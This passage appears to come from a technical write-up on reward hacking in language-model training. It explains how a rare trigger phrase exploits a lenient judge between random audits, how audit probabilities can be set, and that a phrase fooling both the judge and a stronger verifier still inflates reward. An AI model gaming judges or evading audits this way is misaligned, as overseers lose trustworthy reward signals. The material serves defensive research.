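- **Rare triggers.** In steps of 512 responses, a trigger with a 1% share appears about five times per step, but the program audits it only about once every two steps. In between, it collects its full reward.

The designer can choose a different audit probability for each response, as long as each probability is available to the program and is above zero wherever the verifier might err. If the judge tends to be too lenient, it makes sense to audit acceptances more often than rejections, but never auditing rejections would leave false negatives uncorrected.

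The trusted verifier must also be correct. If it is only a stronger judge, the method gives an unbiased estimate of that judge's verdicts, and a phrase that fools both judges raises the reward as much as before.
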